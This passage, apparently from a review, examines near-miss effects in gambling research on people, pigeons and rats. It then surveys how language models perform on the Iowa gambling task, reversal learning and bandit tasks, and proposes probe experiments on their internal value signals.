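A simpler explanation is that a near-miss looks like a win. Clark and colleagues reject it partly because near-misses that slid just past the payline raised the wish to play much more than those that stopped just short, although both look equally close. But their evidence comes from the ratings and from a third region, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, so resemblance could still explain the response in the striatum. The difference between the two kinds of near-miss has also varied between experiments. *Amplified Striatal Responses to Near-Miss Outcomes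 in Pathological Gamblers* (Sescousse, Janssen and colleagues, 2016) found no difference, and reports that a 2013 experiment by Clark's group found stopping short more motivating.

The striatum might also be following a prediction error. As the reel slows and the chosen icon approaches the payline, the player's expectation rises, then collapses if the icon misses. In *Dynamic expectations* (2023), Marciano, Bellier and colleagues tracked this rise and fall in 36 players using scalp electrodes. Between one second and half a second before the reel stopped, brain activity on near-misses that would slide past the payline resembled activity on wins. In the last half-second, near-misses that would stop short resembled wins instead. In another experiment, players could switch between the slot machine and a sure payment while the reel was turning, and their choices followed a similar course.

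These expectations were reasonable, because a win becomes more likely as the right icon approaches. So a different response to near-misses during the spin, or as it ends, need not be a mistake. A difference that persists when the player decides whether to spin again is harder to justify.

### Problem gamblers and people with insula damage

Sescousse and colleagues scanned 22 pathological gamblers and 22 healthy people on a similar machine that paid €5 for a win. Near-misses raised the wish to continue in both groups and produced a stronger response in the striatum than full misses did. The striatal response to near-misses was larger in the gamblers, but the response to wins was about equal in the two groups, so a generally oversensitive reward system is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Near-misses raised the wish to continue no more in the gamblers than in the healthy group, so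 the study does not connect the larger brain response to a stronger urge to play.

Earlier results conflict. The University of Cambridge reported that Clark had found a stronger response to near-misses in gamblers with more symptoms, particularly in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons lie. Sescousse and colleagues cite another study that found a weaker striatal response in pathological gamblers than in healthy people. In their own experiment, they gave each participant sulpiride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, in one of two sessions, and it did not change the response to near-misses. This counts against a simple dopamine explanation, although the dose was fairly low and sulpiride acts only weakly on the D4 receptor, which matters for a similar effect in rats.

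Lesions provide more direct evidence of the insula's role. *Disordered gambling* describes an experiment in which people with insula damage rated how much they wanted to continue after each spin. Near-misses made them less keen to play than full misses did, the reverse of the usual response. The insula, or fibres passing through it, therefore seems to contribute to the effect of near-misses on motivation.

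### Pigeons and rats

Scarf, Miles and colleagues (2011) recorded 163 neurons in five pigeons playing a four-reel machine, in *Brain Cells in the Avian 'Prefrontal Cortex'*. The birds pecked to stop each reel in turn and got food if all four symbols matched. Seventeen neurons changed their firing only when the fourth matching symbol completed a win. Sixteen others changed their firing at the first symbol that didn't match. Five more, which the team called "Near-Miss" neurons, also responded to that first wrong symbol, but their response depended on how many matching symbols had come before it.

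A correct prediction error would follow the same pattern, although the name "near-miss" suggests an error of judgement. A bird that has seen three matching symbols has more reason to expect food than one that has seen a single symbol, so its expectation falls further when the next symbol is wrong. Five neurons out of 163 is also a small number on which to base an account of near-misses.

Animal behaviour gives little support to the idea that near-misses are rewarding. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that pigeons tended to avoid an option with near-misses in favour of one that won equally often without them. In a rat version of the slot machine, one lever started a spin and another collected the winnings, with a time penalty for trying to collect after a loss. The more a losing display resembled a win, the more often the rats tried to collect. But once the food stopped, rats trained with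 near-misses kept starting spins no longer than other rats. The rats seem to have confused near-misses with wins, but near-misses do not seem to have motivated them to keep playing.

### Whether near-misses prolong play

The evidence that near-misses make people play longer, rather than just want to, is weak. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found serious problems in the two best-known positive results.

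In one of them, by Kassinove and Schare, different groups saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After wins and near-misses stopped, the groups played on for an average of about 6, 10 and 7 spins. These averages are unreliable because the spread within each group was larger than its average, and a few persistent players could have produced the peak at 30%. Testing the effect of near-misses in a phase that contained none is also odd. Even so, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* cites 30% as the frequency that drives persistence.

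In the other experiment, by Côté and colleagues, people who continued to see near-misses after the wins had stopped played longer than people who did not. But the first phase had 12 near-misses and 9 wins, and a near-miss came just before every win. Players who took a near-miss as encouragement had therefore learned a real pattern in that phase, where 75% of near-misses were followed by a win on the next spin.

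Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using three circles that lit up from left to right. Three red circles meant a win. In a near-miss the first two were red, while in a "far miss" the last two were red, so the player knew after the first circle that the spin had lost. They trained 178 people on 300 spins with a one-in-five chance of winning, then replaced all the wins with either near-misses or far misses. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued. Two experiments with eight pigeons each also found no significant difference, and the average differences were in opposite directions.

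These experiments are inconclusive because both patterns had two red circles and so were equally similar to a win. If near-misses work by resemblance, the far misses should have worked too, and the groups would not have differed. The method may also be insensitive. In another experiment, pigeons learned that one symbol predicted food and pecked almost exclusively at it, although pecking it had no effect. When the food stopped, showing that symbol on 80% of trials instead of 20% did not make the birds persist longer. Pisklak and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the earlier positive results, but it also weakens their own negative ones.

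Data from casinos avoid some of these problems. A study of 36 people playing electronic roulette found no sign that near-misses increased their playing time or number of bets. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which players who saw near-misses reported more wins. Near-misses clearly affect how people feel and how their brains respond, but a reliable effect on how long people play remains unproven.

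### An index of how near a lottery comes

To compare near-misses across games, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on how the display looks. Crystal represents an outcome as a string of n symbols and measures its distance, d, from the nearest winning string by counting the positions where the two differ. The near-miss index of a lottery is

index = average of (1 − d/n) over all equally likely outcomes.

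A machine with three reels and two symbols, 7 and bar, has eight possible outcomes. If 7-7-7 and bar-bar-bar win, the other six outcomes are each one symbol away from a win, and the index is (2/8 × 1) + (6/8 × 2/3) = 3/4. If 7-7-7 and bar-bar-7 win instead, the chance of winning is still one in four, but two of the losing outcomes are now two symbols away, and the index falls to 2/3.

Crystal interprets the index as a player's perceived chance of winning, and shows that a seller could use this to make lotteries with tiny odds attractive. It is hard to accept that players literally believe the index, since a machine with three reels, three symbols and one winning string has a true chance of 1/27 but an index of 1/3. Dessalles (2011), in *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss*, also gives reason to doubt that distance is enough. When 89 people ranked how infuriating various losses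 would be, near-misses ranked lower if the winning area was split into separate pieces, even though the odds were the same. The index also ignores order, so it treats the near-misses and far misses of Pisklak and colleagues as equal.

It is still useful for designing experiments because it shows how to change which outcomes count as near-misses while keeping the odds and the display the same.

### A proposed near-miss test for language models

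No published experiment appears to have compared how language models respond to near-misses and full misses, so the test below is a proposal. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) varied the goals in the prompts and how freely models could choose their bets, while *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) used machines with different chances of winning.

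The prompt describes a machine with independent spins and three reels, each equally likely to show 7, B or C. A spin costs $1 and a win pays $27, so the player breaks even on average. In half the games only 7-7-7 wins, and in the other half only B-7-7 wins. Both rules give a 1/27 chance of winning and a near-miss index of 1/3.

The test compares the strings 7-7-B and B-7-C. When 7-7-7 wins, 7-7-B is one symbol away and B-7-C is two away. When B-7-7 wins, the distances are reversed. A model that responds only to a pair of 7s would treat 7-7-B the same way under both rules.

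Language models read from left to right, so even a perfect estimate of value would change during the spin. Before the first reel, the expected prize is $27 × 1/27 = $1. One correct symbol raises it to $3 and two raise it to $9. With no discounting, the correct prediction errors are:

| Winning string | Result | Error at reel 1 | Error at reel 2 | Error at reel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-7-7 | 7-7-B (near-miss) | +$2 | +$6 | −$9 |
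| 7-7-7 | B-7-C (full miss) | −$1 | $0 | $0 |
| B-7-7 | 7-7-B (full miss) | −$1 | $0 | $0 |
| B-7-7 | B-7-C (near-miss) | +$2 | +$6 | −$9 |

The prediction errors on any losing spin add up to −$1, but a near-miss has a much larger negative error at the third reel. A prediction-error probe should therefore give different readings there for near-misses and other losses, even if the model makes no mistake. The most important reading is at the later token where the model is about to choose whether to spin again or stop. A value probe should show no difference at that token, because the next spin is worth the same after a near-miss as after any other loss.

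To build the probes, the experimenter could start from existing work on prediction-error signals in language models, but should train them on other games, with no near-misses among the examples. The value probe should first pass a basic check by rising when the prompt states a larger prize or better odds. The model's balance and earlier results should also be identical across conditions. If S is the probe's reading before the next choice, the near-miss effect is

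½ × [S(7-7-B when 7-7-7 wins) − S(7-7-B when B-7-7 wins) + S(B-7-C when B-7-7 wins) − S(B-7-C when 7-7-7 wins)].

Each string and each rule appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any constant preference for a string or a rule cancels out.

If the probe passed the basic check, an effect near zero would suggest that near-misses don't distort the model's estimate of value. If the readings differ between the strings but don't change with the rule, the model is responding to the symbols themselves. A positive effect would mean that the probe reads a higher value after a near-miss, as we might expect if the model were like a gambler who finds near-misses encouraging.

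A positive effect could still come from a network that only counts how many symbols match the winning string in the prompt. Marciano and colleagues ran a version of their game in which a match lost money, and the same change would help test for this. Suppose each spin pays $1 and a full match costs $27. A signal that counts matching symbols would still rise after a near-match, but a signal that treats a near-match as a fraction of a full match's value should now fall, because a full match loses money.

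Even an effect that reverses in this way would show only that the information is present, so the experimenter would also have to intervene. After a full miss, they can steer the model by adding the average difference in activations between near-misses and full misses, then see whether it spins again more often. After a near-miss, they can remove that direction, using a random direction of the same size as a control. If the model normally plays on more after near-misses, and only removing the near-miss direction eliminates the difference, then the signal contributes to the choice. If play does not change, the probe has found a distinction that the model can represent but does not use when it decides whether to continue.

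## How language models play the Iowa task and reversal learning

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so experimenters running a gambling task have to send it the rules and the game so far before every choice. This makes the task easier in one respect than the human version, because the model can look back at the cards it has turned over, while people have to remember them.

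### High scores on the Iowa task

Li and colleagues gave the Iowa task to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek's R1. Each model played 120 games of 80 rounds, and 120 people played one game each. All five models scored higher than the people. In the last ten rounds, people took about 62% of their cards from the good decks, GPT-4o took 71%, and the other four models took at least 95%.

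The team then fitted a learning model to the choices. It turns money into utility in the same way as the model that Steingroever and colleagues examined, with a power that shrinks large amounts and a separate weight on losses. But it updates the expectation E for each deck differently:

chosen deck: E ← A × E + utility

other decks: E ← A × E

Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, although it measures memory. Every expectation is multiplied by A each round, so the closer A is to 1, the longer old results count. After ten more rounds, a result keeps about 3% of its weight at the human average of 0.71 and about 55% at Claude's 0.94.

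| Player | Deck C, last 10 rounds | Deck D, last 10 rounds | Memory (A) | Power applied to amounts | Weight on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

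The exponents differ even more than the memory parameters. With the human value of 0.32, a loss ten times larger counts only about twice as much, while with GPT-4o's 0.95 it counts about nine times as much. A player with an exponent of 0.95 is unlikely to underweight a rare but heavy penalty, which is the mistake that makes deck B attractive to people.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often a deck gives penalties, because people split their late choices evenly between C and D and the models did not. But Claude preferred the deck with rare penalties and o4-mini preferred the one with frequent penalties, so the models don't share a dislike of frequent losses. Because the two decks pay the same on average, a model loses nothing by settling on one, and a habit of settling early could turn a slight preference into lopsided choices.

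*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a larger human sample, comparing 1,763 Chinese students with DeepSeek-V3 and two GLM models, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 games with a plain prompt and 48 with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. With the plain prompt, the two GLM models repeated themselves without adapting, and the researchers excluded those games. In the remaining games, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students did on average, and about as much as the best 48 students (the top 3%). That is impressive, but the comparison leaves out the games the models played worst.

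In both studies, the language models chose more consistently than people and responded more accurately to amounts. The results on memory conflict, because in Zhang and colleagues' fits people retained past value better than the language models did. The studies used different language models, decks and learning models. Zhang and colleagues' learning model separates value from exploration, which means choosing a deck because the player hasn't tried it lately. In a learning model without exploration, a person who leaves a good deck to check another may appear to have forgotten how good it was. Until someone fits both learning models to the same games, we can't safely conclude from either result who remembers more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that somatic markers may help people integrate past outcomes, but they did not test this.

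### Whether models recognise the game

Researchers have published on the Iowa task since 1994, so a model's training data probably includes the fact that decks C and D are the good ones. A model that has memorized this can score well without learning anything from the cards. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the deck letters with random three-letter strings and rotated which string stood for which deck. Li and colleagues turned the decks into numbered treasure chests, changed the payoffs and rotated the order of the options.

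These changes stop a model from relying on the labels, but it might still recognise the task. The prompt in Li and colleagues' study keeps the loan of 2,000 and the hint that some options are worse than others, and the options with small rewards are still the good ones. The team tried 19 variations with GPT-4o, such as doubling every score or adding 100 to it, and the model's preferences stayed the same. But none of the score changes altered which decks were good. A stronger control would make the high-paying decks the better ones in half of the games. A model relying on what it had read would then start with the wrong decks in those games.

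*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of seven psychological tests for language models. Li, Wang and colleagues made the numbers in the tests adjustable, reasoning that a model may have memorised a task's format but can't know the settings in advance. However, their easy settings are close to the classic ones. Their Iowa task still has decks that pay $100 and $50, with a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,250 from one of the bad decks, and their reversal task uses odds of 80% and 20%. These settings do little to protect against memorisation, though other settings could.

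### Fixed bets and old sorting rules

Li and colleagues also used two related tests. In one, the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten boxes of two colours, guesses the colour of the box hiding a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score. The odds are visible, so there is nothing to learn. People bet little when the colours were split 6 to 4 and much more at 9 to 1. The models' bets changed less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, while Gemini typically bet under 30% and scored below the human participants.

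Li and colleagues describe the flat bets as a lack of risk adjustment, which clinicians associate with addiction and depression. This is misleading for the models that bet high, because the instructions ask the player to maximise points. A larger favourable bet earns more on average, so 95% is the correct bet at all odds. A player who preferred steady growth would bet 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which is closer to what people did. The high flat bets may therefore reflect a literal reading of the goal more than an inability to judge risk.

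The other test was the Wisconsin card-sorting task, where the sorting rule changes after eight correct answers in a row. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more correct matches than people did. But Claude, Gemini and o4-mini made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by answering at random, while people did the opposite.

Results from *Reflection-Bench* suggest that models sometimes fall back on an earlier rule, rather than just being slow to drop the latest one. Its 16 models sorted by shape, colour and number in turn, for 12 trials per rule, then repeated the sequence. Average accuracy was 80%, 44% and 26% in the first round and 76%, 47% and 45% in the second. If the models had only been slow to drop the latest rule, accuracy should have stayed low when shape returned after number. Instead it rose from 26% to 76%, so the models seem to have fallen back on shape whenever they were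 unsure. Shape always came first, so the experiment can't show whether they preferred shape itself or the first rule they had learned.

### Reversals with three hidden states

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed study of reversal learning. Wang, Ward and Zhang tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a choice between two planets, E and V, where each visit wins or loses 100 gold coins. In the prompt, they warned the models that the better planet might change several times and required them to answer with a single letter.

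At any moment the game was in one of three hidden states. In the first, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%; in the second, both won 50% of the time; in the third, E won 20% and V 80%. A state ended once the model had picked the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials. The target was the better planet or, when the odds were even, the planet that had been worse in the previous state. On the fixed schedule the states cycled in a set order, and on the random schedule the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

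| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
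| People | Separate task | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Regret is the expected reward lost by choosing the worse planet, summed over the 20 trials after the state changes, or fewer if the state ends sooner. All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, people switched about half the time, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 between a fifth and a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek almost never. The human figures come from a separate task, so people may not have faced the same sequence of states. But the gap in lose-shift rates is large, and it is the clearest evidence in the table that the models react too little to losses.

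The other columns need more careful interpretation. A player choosing at random has a 50% chance of winning in every state, and so would win about 125 of 250 trials. No model did much better than that, which weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a model can adapt rigidly and still earn a high total. High totals are difficult under the switch rule because the better planet changes soon after the player finds it.

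A player who never switched would be right throughout half of the uneven states and wrong for all 16 trials of the others, for an average regret of 480 coins. DeepSeek's regret was close to this on the random schedule. On the fixed schedule it was 812 coins, which is far worse, so failure to switch cannot alone explain that result.

The perseveration figures are the least reliable. No state lasts more than 16 trials, yet DeepSeek's average is 27. The count continues until the model first leaves the old favourite, even if the odds have changed again and the old favourite has become the better choice. On the random schedule, the odds can also go from 80/20 to even and back to the same 80/20, so that staying with the old favourite is correct but still counts as perseveration. This affects a quarter of the uneven states on the random schedule and none on the fixed one.

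Wang and colleagues found that the random schedule made models persevere longer while lowering their regret, and concluded that unpredictability makes models more rigid. The way they count perseveration could produce at least part of that pattern. The lose-shift rates only weakly support the conclusion, since the rates fell slightly for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 and not at all for DeepSeek.

### What the two learning rates mean

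To explain the low lose-shift rates, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model with separate learning rates for wins (η⁺) and losses (η⁻). Rewards are r = +1 for a win and r = −1 for a loss, and only the chosen option changes:

δ = r − Q

after a win: Q ← Q + η⁺δ

after a loss: Q ← Q + η⁻δ

Suppose a player has fully learned the 80/20 odds, and so values the better option at 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and the other at −0.6. The odds then swap and the old favourite loses, giving a prediction error of δ = −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. People's fitted learning rate for losses is 0.755, so this one loss lowers the old favourite's value to 0.6 − 0.755 × 1.6 = −0.61, about equal to the other option's −0.6.

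GPT-5.2's loss rate on the random schedule is 0.112, so the same loss lowers the value only to 0.42. After n losses in a row the value is −1 + 1.6 × 0.888ⁿ, so it takes 12 losses to reach −0.6. By the same calculation, Gemini-3 (0.259) needs 5 losses and DeepSeek (0.030) needs 46. These numbers help compare the fitted rates, but they do not predict actual play. States ended too quickly for most values to settle at ±0.6, and GPT-5.2 switched after about one loss in five.

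### Different fits for the same choices

People probably know that the odds can swap and treat a surprising loss as a sign that they have. This is a more plausible explanation for the high human learning rates, 0.935 for wins and 0.755 for losses, than the literal reading that people forget almost everything before the last trial. The fitted model cannot represent beliefs about hidden states, so it can only imitate the jump after a surprising loss with a high learning rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ask readers to compare the rates between players, without treating them as psychological constants.

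A low rate of switching after wins is ambiguous too. The team also fitted a version in which the option not chosen learns as if it had received the opposite result, scaled by a factor κ between 0 and 1. If both values start at zero, the chance of repeating a choice after a first win is about

1 / (1 + e^(−βη⁺(1 + κ))),

where β sets how strictly the player follows the values. Only the product βη⁺(1 + κ) matters here. A player who repeats 95% of the time could have β = 7, η⁺ = 0.42 and κ = 0, or β = 3, η⁺ = 0.98 and κ = 0, or β = 3.5, η⁺ = 0.47 and κ = 0.8. Later trials help to separate these combinations, but only partly.

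DeepSeek's results depend on whether the fit includes κ. With κ, its β is 2.5 on both the fixed and the random schedule, and η⁺ hardly changes. Without κ, β rises from 3.3 on the fixed schedule to 7.5 on the random one, while η⁺ falls from 0.42 to 0.14, which could suggest that the random schedule made its choices more rigid. Similarly, GPT-5.2 needs 12 losses to reach indifference in the fit without κ but only 6 in the fit with κ, where each loss also raises the value of the option it did not choose.

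The best-fitting model in a set can still describe behaviour badly, so experimenters can check it by letting it play and comparing its choices with the real ones. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) did this for a strategic game. A reinforcement-learning model fitted best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt, but the simulated choices generally failed to reproduce the observed behaviour. No learning model fitted Gemini's choices better than a reference player that picked moves at random with the game's equilibrium probabilities.

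The same study found that repeated runs of one model under one prompt have almost identical parameters. Li and colleagues' results also show this, with a standard deviation of A of 0.126 among people and 0.0015 among GPT-4o's games. Running a model 200 times is therefore more like testing one person 200 times than testing 200 people. It accurately measures how that model behaves with that prompt, but the small spread makes any difference from people look very large when standardised.

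### Predictions that a probe could test

The fits make different predictions about what happens inside the model, and behaviour alone can't show which is right. The table shows the two values over three consecutive losses after a reversal. The first two accounts use GPT-5.2's fitted rates on the random schedule. The third assumes a simplified player who knows that one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and who starts out 95% sure which is which. Each loss quadruples the odds that this player is mistaken.

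| Losses in a row | Chosen option learns alone: old favourite / other option | Both options learn: old favourite / other option | Player infers the hidden state: old favourite / other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 / −0.60 | +0.60 / −0.60 | +0.54 / −0.54 |
| 1 | +0.42 / −0.60 | +0.46 / −0.48 | +0.39 / −0.39 |
| 2 | +0.26 / −0.60 | +0.33 / −0.38 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.60 | +0.21 / −0.28 | −0.33 / +0.33 |

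The unchosen option's value is the most informative, because the player has received no new result from that option. Over a run of losses, this value stays constant if the player updates only the chosen option, rises in shrinking steps if the player updates both, and rises in growing steps if the player infers the state. An experimenter could train a probe for value on prompts that state each option's odds, then read the probe after each loss in games where the model has to work out the odds. Training on stated odds would avoid building any of these three accounts into the probe.

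In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which behaviour also distinguishes inference from relearning. A player sees one of four nonsense words and answers left or right. The correct answers for all four words sometimes change at once, without warning. A player who learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word, while one who infers the change needs only one mistake. The researchers counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the next word after the first mistake was reliably above chance.

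In such sessions, people recovered to over 90% correct on the next word and models to about 80%. The quick recovery partly reflects how the team selected the sessions, so the frequency of these sessions is more informative. Models showed inference less often than people, and larger models showed it more often than smaller ones. In the open models that the team later trained on examples of the task, inference appeared in 16% of sessions before training and 76% after.

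Even in sessions without inference, a probe applied before the next word appeared could identify the current hidden context with about 90% accuracy. The models contained this information but did not apply it to the other words.

### Rigid choices when the odds stay the same

A model that fails to switch after a reversal might have a specific difficulty with change, or it might have a general tendency to repeat choices. Bandit games in which each option has its own fixed chance of giving a reward can help distinguish these explanations. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played 200 two-option games of 100 trials under several sampling settings.

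When both options paid 25% of the time, the models nearly always started with the one named first. At the setting that removes almost all randomness from the output, they chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games, while people split their choices about evenly. This repetition didn't reduce the models' wins, because both options were equally good. When one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 1% to 2% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 10%. At their best settings, the models won 73 or 74 times, close to the best possible average of 75. Repeating choices is nearly optimal in such a game and substantially reduces wins only when the odds change.

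Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, did not produce sensible exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and its total dropped to 50. About 2% of its answers were invalid.

The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and β was almost always at its upper limit of 5. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a real feature of the models' choices, but an estimate at its limit shows only that a higher value would have fit the data better. They suggest testing whether β is high because the learning model lacks a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their value. Luo and colleagues' stickiness term would add that tendency.

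### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Training language models on human choices might make them play more like people. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on human data from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's next choices well, and its makers propose using it to simulate participants.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur can play the tasks itself as well as predict other players' choices. In a prediction test, the prompt contains the earlier choices of a real or simulated player, and the model predicts the next one. When the model plays alone, the prompt contains its own earlier choices. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good play. For example, if a player switches options ten times in 100 trials, a rule that always repeats the last choice predicts about 90% of the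 choices correctly, but it never switches when it plays alone.

The team used a reversal task in which the two options' reward odds, 80% and 20%, swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Q-learner better than the original Llama did. When it played alone, though, it reversed only weakly, and in some of the 32 runs it never left the first option. The original Llama reversed more like the Q-learner. In another bandit task, people are known to explore more when they have more choices left to make, but Centaur did not. On card sorting, which it was not trained on, it made many more errors than people.

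*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) offers a possible explanation by showing how much a predictor can learn from past choices alone. Xie trained Llama 3.1 70B, using a method similar to Centaur's, to predict the choices of artificial players whose rule was known. The players chose among four options with drifting rewards. In the most telling condition, they followed the rewards apart from some random choices. Llama typically assigned the player's actual choice a probability of 68%. A second version that was not given the rewards still assigned it 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. A player who follows rewards tends to stay with a good option, so earlier choices carry much of the same information as the rewards.

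Xie then replaced each player's rewards in the prompt with those of another player. Under the players' true rule, the typical probability of the recorded choices fell from 70% to 9%, but the probability Llama gave them fell only from 68% to 56%. Llama had learned to rely more on the player's earlier choices than on the rewards. A model like that would have no player's choices to rely on when it played alone, which might explain Centaur's failed reversals, but Xie did not test Centaur itself.

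*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), although critical of Centaur, notes that Centaur's makers let it play one task alone. In this two-step task, some people plan using the structure of the game and others repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduced the human mixture of strategies, so its problem with playing alone does not affect every task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since a network like it could fit any data with enough regularity. This may not matter for simulating participants, but a failure to reverse does matter, because reversal is what a reversal learning task measures.

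### What explicit reasoning changes

The high Iowa scores and the poor reversal learning come from studies that required different kinds of answers from the models. Li and colleagues required a written reason before every choice, and two of their models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length by design. In the reversal and bandit studies by Wang, Ward and Zhang, the models had to answer with one letter. Some of the apparent difference between the tasks may therefore come from how much the models could think before answering.

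In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated two skills that reasoning might improve, sampling evidence and drawing inferences from it. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable at any moment, and then names the biased one. The team measured inference by comparing the player's answer with the best answer from the same evidence, and sampling by comparing the evidence the player gathered with what a near-optimal player would have gathered.

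People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded about 61% of the time. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' inference, and the strongest models matched or exceeded people on it. It improved their sampling only slightly, and the best quarter of human players still sampled clearly better. Models that reasoned little or not at all did no better in long games than in short ones, despite the extra evidence. We might therefore expect reasoning to help a model in a reversal task recognise that a run of losses means the options have swapped, but to do less to make it check the other option before it has to.

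In *Reflection-Bench*, asking for step-by-step reasoning clearly helped models with card sorting but made little difference to reversal learning, where most models already followed a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. In a harder version of the game, the winning option swapped every two trials. The simple rule scores only 50% there, because it loses the first trial of every pair and wins the second. A player who notices the pattern can win every time, but none of the 16 models detected it in 40 trials.

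In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast with extended reasoning on and off. The models repeatedly picked one of two opponents for a game of rock–paper–scissors. One opponent gave a 70% chance of winning for 40 trials, and then the odds reversed. In half the conditions, the prompt also described the first opponent with a line such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

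The description made all four models slower to respond to the reversal. GPT-5.2 and Grok hardly adapted, while Claude remained fairly flexible, and extended reasoning did little to reduce the effect. Forty trials of losing to Sam should outweigh one sentence, although a model that relies on its instructions has some reason to keep picking Sam, since nothing in the prompt corrects the claim. This also matters for the design of gambling tasks, because the effect of a helpful hint in the prompt can look like perseveration.

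### Newer models that choose between tools

Models increasingly work as agents, which call software tools and see the results. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a reversal task for this setting. The agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time. In a 90-turn session, the reliable group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye also ran branches in which the last two changes did not happen, to separate the effect of a change from the effect of a long session.

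Three of the four models often settled into a fixed routine. When the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left out the new reliable group on 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 instead kept calling several groups at once, so it completed 87% of the tasks after the same kind of change, although only about a quarter of its calls went to the reliable group. A player in a card game can't use this strategy because they can turn over only one card at a time. GPT-5.5's result suggests that a model can cope well with hidden changes without working out which option is now the good one.

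Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score was the share of calls that went to the reliable group, multiplied across all the changes in a session. The instruction raised it from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.13 to 0.15 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently follow the feedback but did not do so by default. The other two models may have real difficulty abandoning a routine, since telling them exactly when to switch made little difference.

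## Signals of value and prediction error inside language models

A learning model can fit a player's choices well without matching what the player computes, so the next step is to look for value and prediction error in the language model's activations. Demircan and colleagues were the first to apply the whole procedure from brain research to a large language model.

### A prediction-error feature in Llama

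Llama 3 70B played a simplified two-step task. Its first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and gave no points. A second choice of left or right then gave some points and ended the episode. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with the record of the game so far in the prompt. The experimenters chose at random in the first seven episodes so that the record would cover more of the options. Llama then scored clearly higher than a random player and often found the best route, while the smaller 8B version played at about chance level.

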